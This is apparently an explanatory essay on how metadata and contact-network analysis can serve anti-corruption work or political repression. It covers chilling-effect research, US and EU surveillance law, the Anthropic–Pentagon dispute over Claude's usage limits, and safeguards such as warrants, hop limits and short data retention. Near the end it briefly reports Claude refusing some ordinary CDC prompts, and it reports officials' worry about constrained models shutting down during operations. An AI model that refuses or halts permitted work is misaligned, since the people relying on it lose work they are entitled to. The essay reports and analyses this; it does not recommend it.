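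Errors of this kind can also multiply. On the Aksu list, an earlier detention was a reason for suspicion, and so was being related to a detainee, so each wrongful detention became a new seed for further suspicion. Harrison and Wisniak describe a similar loop, in which a flag leads to closer surveillance and the additional data seems to confirm the flag. The loop continues when no court tests the original claim.

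But low precision also causes problems for the government. Fear makes people obey only if they believe obedience will keep them safe, and IJOP eventually flagged even a police officer who had forced many people into the camps. An official told Human Rights Watch that there were too many alerts to check properly. Officers would ask leading questions, such as whether a villager had been working in the fields, and record that everything was fine. A system like this can control a population while giving its leaders poor information about who opposes them.

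### Does surveillance silence people?

The most direct evidence on metadata is a 2008 survey of about 1,000 Germans by the polling firm Forsa, commissioned by opponents of a new law that required companies to keep everyone's communications metadata. About half said the law would deter them from phoning or emailing a psychotherapist, marriage counsellor or drug counsellor if they needed one. Only about one in 13 said they had already avoided a phone call or email because of the law. The second figure is more useful because people often predict their own behaviour badly, though it is still self-reported.

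Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the revelations about the NSA in June 2013. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and the earlier upward trend reversed. This is good evidence that people read less about a sensitive subject. But the study had no randomly chosen comparison group that had not heard the news, so other events could explain part of the fall. It also did not measure whether people avoided joining groups.

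Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) tested the effect in an experiment with 255 participants. She reminded a randomly chosen group that the government might monitor their online activity, then asked all participants whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American airstrikes. The reminder made some people less willing to express an opinion they thought was unpopular, mainly those who considered surveillance justified. The study measured only what people said they would do about an invented post, in a country where commenting was unlikely to lead to prison.

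Other studies found little or no deterrence. Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) used records of web activity and found that interest in privacy rose briefly after the NSA revelations, but people's behaviour hardly changed. Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel's *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020) examined more than 300 million tweets. Well-known Saudis criticised the government less after it had imprisoned them, but their followers criticised it more, and other prominent critics carried on. That study tested the effect of prison rather than surveillance, but its results suggest that fear does not always spread along network ties.

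Much harsher surveillance may have larger effects, though researchers can't easily separate them from the effects of the punishment that accompanies it. Xinjiang's police database records falling attendance at mosques while the authorities were also detaining people for religious practice. In eastern China, police closely watch Yang Guoliang, a farmer who has campaigned for years against the seizure of his family's land. His relatives have broken off contact with him because the officers who follow him unnerve them.

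Even a direct warning can fail to deter protesters when their movement is large. In January 2014, people near clashes in Kyiv received a text telling them they were "registered as a participant in a mass disturbance". The protests continued, and President Viktor Yanukovych fled the following month.

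## Weighing accountability against repression, and the rules that could separate them

Governments, newspapers and volunteers can run the same software on the same kinds of records, and much of the disagreement over how widely it should be used is about who would use it most. People who want wider use mostly picture reporters and prosecutors investigating the powerful, while people who want limits picture a government investigating its critics.

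### The case for wider use

Corruption depends on ties that the people involved conceal. A deputy minister may lawfully award a road contract, the contractor may lawfully lend money to a small company, and the deputy minister's brother-in-law may lawfully own that company. The connection between these facts makes them a crime, and each fact may be recorded in a different register. Covert foreign influence can work the same way, for instance when a lobbyist's real client is a foreign government.

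The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists has built much of its work on finding such connections. For the Panama Papers in 2016, it made 11.5 million documents leaked from a law firm searchable and mapped ties between people, companies and addresses. More than 350 reporters took part, a team that few newsrooms could assemble. The volunteers who mapped the Epstein emails found that language models reduce the labour of sorting documents. A local newspaper or a small court could therefore now attempt this kind of investigation.

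Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption, wants public registers of the people who really own companies. Bellingcat goes further and defends buying leaked phone records when the police answer to the suspect. The best argument for both positions is that victims of official abuse often cannot rely on the state to investigate it. Officials also have a weaker claim to secrecy about public contracts than private citizens have about their phone calls.

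### The case for limits

The Just Security article on the Pentagon's AI contracts, whose author works at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, draws its argument from the US Army's surveillance of Americans during the Vietnam War. The Army used some 1,500 agents to monitor and infiltrate civil rights, anti-war and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Software can now assemble much of such a file from purchased records, without agents having to infiltrate a group.

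Governments also have far more data than their critics do. According to the same article, US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. At that rate, it gains as many records every ten seconds as the Panama Papers had documents, though each record contains much less.

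A newspaper can embarrass the people it identifies, but a state can search their homes, cancel their visas or arrest them. Powerful targets can also pay to hide, using shell companies, couriers and assistants' phones, while most protesters carry a phone registered in their own name.

Even professionals who try to hide can leave trails, as the CIA team in Milan and the officers who followed Navalny did. But investigators in both cases started from a known crime, and they have no such starting point for a bribe that nobody has noticed.

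### Four questions to ask of any search

Neither case is right about every use, so it helps to ask four questions about a particular search: who has the data, who chooses the seed, whom a mistake would harm and how badly, and whether the accused can respond.

States and phone companies hold nearly all phone records, which strengthens the case for limiting their use. Wider use is easier to justify for company registers, as long as outsiders can read them. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a rule that opened ownership registers to the general public, citing the owners' privacy. It accepted that journalists and anti-corruption groups have a legitimate interest in the information, and a 2024 EU directive gives them access on that basis. This seems a reasonable compromise, because it helps people investigate the powerful without exposing everyone's phone calls.

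A seed can come from an event, such as a suspicious contract, or from a person's opinions. An agency's title doesn't reliably show which it will use. In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament put the country's two main anti-corruption bodies under the control of the prosecutor general, a political appointee who could then have decided whom they investigated. Parliament restored their independence nine days later, after protests.

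A newspaper can also publish a false accusation that stays online for decades, but the person accused can usually read it, publish a denial and sue. Someone whom a government secretly marks as a suspect may never learn that the map exists.

### One map, two readers

Suppose a deputy minister has just awarded a contractor a bridge, and a journalist has published an article questioning the price. The phone records of six people contain these ties:

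| Person | In contact with | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Deputy minister, contractor, journalist, union organiser | 7.5 |
| Deputy minister | Lawyer, civil servant | 1.5 |
| Journalist | Lawyer, civil servant | 1.5 |
| Civil servant | Deputy minister, journalist | 0.5 |
| Contractor | Lawyer | 0 |
| Union organiser | Lawyer | 0 |

An anti-corruption prosecutor starts from the contractor. The lawyer is one hop away and the deputy minister is two, so the lawyer could have passed on a bribe. The prosecutor asks a court for records of the contractor's payments to the lawyer and of the deputy minister's mortgage. These records may show that the contractor's money paid off the mortgage, or that the contractor hired the lawyer over a boundary dispute. The journalist and the union organiser are also two hops from the contractor, but only because they use the same lawyer.

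A political police officer starts from the journalist. The civil servant, one hop away, works for the deputy minister and is probably the source of the story. The lawyer connects the journalist to the union and has the highest betweenness, and so looks like the organiser of an opposition network. The officer can make arrests without checking either guess.

| | Prosecutor | Political police |
|---|---|---|
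| Who has the data? | Phone company, which releases some under a court order | Police, who hold everyone's records |
| Who chooses the seed? | Prosecutor, because of the contract, with a judge's approval | Officer, because of the article |
| What does a mistake cost? | A lost case, and damage to the lawyer's reputation | Little for the police, but perhaps prison for the civil servant |
| Can the accused answer? | Yes, at a trial with the evidence disclosed | Only in an interrogation, without seeing the map |

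Both readers see the same betweenness scores. If the police arrest the civil servant, they also remove the best witness to the bribe, so repression can protect corruption.

The prosecutor's search also creates a risk, because it puts the journalist in a government file, two hops from the contractor. If the government later takes over the prosecutor's office, one more hop from the journalist leads to the civil servant.

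### American law and purchased data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, which usually means that police need a warrant based on probable cause. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that the amendment does not protect the numbers people dial, because callers voluntarily share them with the phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to apply that reasoning to location, so police now need a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of records of a phone's movements.

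On June 29, 2026, the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes how police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union obtained a geofence warrant, which covers every phone in an area at a given time. The area extended 150 metres from the building. Google gave police increasingly detailed information about a shrinking group of users, and finally three names. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining this data was a search, even though it revealed only about two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements.

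The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled the search unconstitutional because Google and the police narrowed the list without a judge's supervision. Her objection could apply equally to contact chaining, where a judge may approve the seed but analysts decide which of its contacts to pursue.

Neither ruling directly covers records of who phoned whom, although according to NC Criminal Law, *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on the 1979 reasoning for digital data. Just Security reports that federal agencies also argue that the warrant requirement applies only when they compel a company to hand over records. On that view, an agency that needs a warrant to make an app company identify the phones at a rally can buy a list of phones there from a broker without a warrant.

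A 2024 policy framework for the intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of "sensitive" commercially available information, meaning personal data that governments buy from brokers. The framework does not list location data as sensitive. Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information or reveals their pattern of life, and chooses which controls to apply, such as written approval for searches or deletion of Americans' details.

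Congress has tried to close the gap. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The similar Government Surveillance Reform Act was still pending in mid-2026.

President Trump replaced the Biden administration's rules on AI in national security on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) forbids using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". That wording does not restrict purchases, which the agencies consider lawful. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable in court. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

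The memorandum ordered officials to issue a governance policy within 90 days, by September 3. It is unclear whether they did. The policy seems to have attracted no public notice by early December, and the memorandum does not require them to publish it.

### Limits in Europe

The EU's highest court has restricted the collection of records as well as access to them. In 2014 it struck down a directive that made phone companies keep everyone's metadata. In 2016 it ruled that governments may not order general retention of traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime. It allowed an exception in 2020, permitting such an order for a limited period when a country faces a genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security.

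The same judgment allows governments to use software that screens everyone's metadata for suspicious patterns only during such a threat, and the criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory. A person must also re-examine each match before the authorities act against anyone. In 2021 the court added that a public prosecutor running a case cannot approve police access to the records, because approval must come from someone independent.

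Governments have been slow to give up general retention. Belgium's constitutional court annulled retention laws in 2015 and 2021, and Belgium has since passed another, the subject of Advocate General Szpunar's 2026 opinion. The EU court's rules also don't cover everything intelligence agencies do. They apply when a government makes a phone company keep or hand over data, but if an agency intercepts the traffic with its own equipment, only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights apply.

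The EU's AI Act bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It allows software that helps a person assess a suspect's involvement when verifiable facts already link the suspect to a crime. So a two-hop map around a known smuggler would probably be lawful, as long as an officer did not treat it as proof. The Act classifies police tools that profile people during investigations as high-risk, which brings duties to keep logs and provide human oversight, and in many cases gives people a right to an explanation. In 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

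The EU AI Act does not apply to AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A police force that maps a drug gang has to follow the Act, but an intelligence service that maps a protest movement with the same software does not. European law limits bulk collection much more than American law does, but its protections are weakest in national security work, where political policing is most likely.

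### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over Anthropic's Claude models has tested whether a supplier can set limits that the law does not. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

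Anthropic's chief executive publicly defended the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported using AI for foreign intelligence but not for mass domestic surveillance. He argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. In emails to the Pentagon, he added that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

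The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that no further restriction was needed because law and policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military decisions. Officials cited a December 2025 meeting at which, by their account, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to request an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that its control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations.

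On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for threats of sabotage by an adversary, and banned military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior official emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

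A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation on September 25 in a 2–1 ruling. The majority gave weight to the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The same court had refused in April to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

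On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Unless it does, the designation the appeals court upheld remains in force.

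These rulings concern the government's treatment of Anthropic and do not settle what counts as mass surveillance. The Pentagon's assurance on that point is weak because the department does not consider its large purchases of Americans' data mass surveillance. Its objection to a supplier's veto is stronger, since voters cannot remove a chief executive. But the Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

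### What other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon during the dispute and revised it within days. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the revised terms rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. Under those terms, intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the contract, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used" for such surveillance. Another clause prohibits "deliberate" tracking.

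The digital rights group EFF calls the word "deliberate" a red flag, because agencies often collect Americans' data incidentally. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* raises the same concern about large datasets. Suppose an analyst starts from a foreign phone number and the second hop brings in 5,000 Americans. The analyst did not set out to track any of them, so the clause might not apply.

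In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on its classified networks.

### What a supplier can prevent

A supplier can refuse a sale or train its model to decline certain requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

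Once a customer runs the model on its own systems, the supplier has much less control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not see those either. If an analyst had used Claude to map a protest movement, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a lawsuit. A cloud provider has more control. Microsoft cut off some services to Israel's Unit 8200, though it did so after press reports.

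A company's restriction also binds only its own customers. The Pentagon can use another model, and a two-hop map doesn't require a language model. Memorandum 11 further weakens suppliers because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the agencies depend on. With limited exceptions, agencies must also end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with this policy.

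Anthropic's refusal made the definition of surveillance a public issue, and OpenAI added its clause on purchased data three days after Trump's order. A supplier's refusal can therefore slow a misuse and draw attention to it, but it cannot replace a law that covers every supplier.

### Safeguards and captured overseers

**Requiring a warrant for each seed** lets a judge stop a search that starts from someone's opinions. The evidence that judges do so is mixed. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected only 11 of about 34,000 surveillance applications from 1979 to 2012, but its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators in 2013 that about a quarter of applications in a recent three-month period had changed substantially during the court's review. In *Chatrie*, EFF reports, the trial judge found that the warrant lacked probable cause for everyone in the area but still admitted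 the evidence because police had relied on the warrant in good faith. If the government controls judges' careers, a warrant may be a formality.

**Hop limits.** Stopping at two hops instead of three can keep millions of people out of a search, but nobody appears to have compared hop limits in real investigations. Officials can also get around a limit by making each of a suspect's contacts a new seed, which lets a two-hop search reach the third hop. The authorities in Xinjiang did something similar when they treated a detainee's relatives as suspects.

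Query logs that outsiders review are most useful against employees who break the rules. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, reported 12 confirmed cases over ten years of staff deliberately misusing surveillance systems, often to check on their partners. An audit caught one employee within days, but several cases were discovered only because the employee confessed. Logs are much less useful when the leadership has ordered the abuse, because the search will look authorised. A government can also disable the reviewer. In January 2025 Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had exposed how little the phone-record programme achieved, leaving the board without a quorum.

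*openPDS* (de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues, 2014) proposes keeping each person's metadata in a secure personal store. A service sends its question as code, and the store runs the code on the raw data and returns only the answer. A music app could choose the next song without learning where the user had been. Police could similarly ask whether two phones were near each other on the night of a crime without receiving either phone's movements.

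de Montjoye and colleagues tried the system in two small studies, one on mental health and one with 70 young parents in Italy. Participants in the first were comfortable with it and valued being able to delete their data, which police could hardly allow a suspect to do. Neither study involved investigators. Someone would also have to limit the questions, because 20 yes-or-no answers can be enough to single out one person in a million. A captured overseer could simply approve the question "Who was at the protest?"

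**Disclosure to the accused.** Defence lawyers in the Hariri case could challenge the location evidence because they knew how the prosecution had produced it. In *United States v. Moalin*, the appeals court held that prosecutors must notify defendants when they intend to use evidence derived from foreign intelligence surveillance. To be useful, disclosure of a machine-learning score would have to include the training data and the error rate, because a list of calls would not explain the score.

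Officials can avoid disclosure by finding the same evidence another way and concealing the original tip. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration had trained agents to do this. Officials can also invoke state secrets, as the US government did against the journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem. A right to disclosure at trial does not help people whom a government detains without trial.

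**Short retention** depends less on honest officials, because nobody can search deleted records. Keeping less data helps, but in a re-identification test by Creţu and colleagues, one week of records on a target and their contacts was enough to pick out the right person about half the time. Deletion also fails if a data broker or another agency keeps a copy.

Google has gone further by keeping location history on users' devices instead of its own servers. As Justice Samuel Alito noted in his *Chatrie* dissent, police can no longer get it from the company with a geofence warrant. But investigators of the powerful lose evidence too. Bellingcat relied on travel records from 2017 to identify the men who followed Navalny in 2020, and the Hariri prosecutors needed months of old call records. A repressive government can undo the protection by ordering companies to retain data, as Russia has done.
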